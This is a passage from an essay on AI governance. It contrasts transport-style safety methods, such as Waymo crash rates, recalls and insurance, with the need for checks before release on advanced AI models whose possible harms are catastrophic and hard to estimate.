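Both public and private operators also need supervision from someone who can stop them. Metrorail's supervisors and Australia's ombudsman lacked that power or didn't use it effectively. The case for making operators pay for the harm they cause also applies widely, but only while they can afford to pay.

Other methods from transport depend on harms being small enough that people can recover from them and learn from repeated cases. Waymo can demonstrate its safety with crash rates because its cars have had enough injury crashes to calculate them, and it can expand gradually because the harm from any one crash is limited. Recalls and insurance premiums improve safety after something has gone wrong. These methods should work for AI errors in customer service or routine programming, where people can find and repair the damage.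 For a model that could help someone start a pandemic, the checks have to come before release.

The argument against delay is also weaker for advanced AI. The estimate of the harm from stopping Waymo's service is based on hundreds of observed crashes. Delaying an advanced AI model might also lead to deaths, for example by postponing a medical discovery, but the danger of releasing it is much harder to estimate. If release had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that killed ten million people, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths. If the chance were one in 100,000, the expected toll would be 100, and years of safe customer service could not show which estimate was closer.
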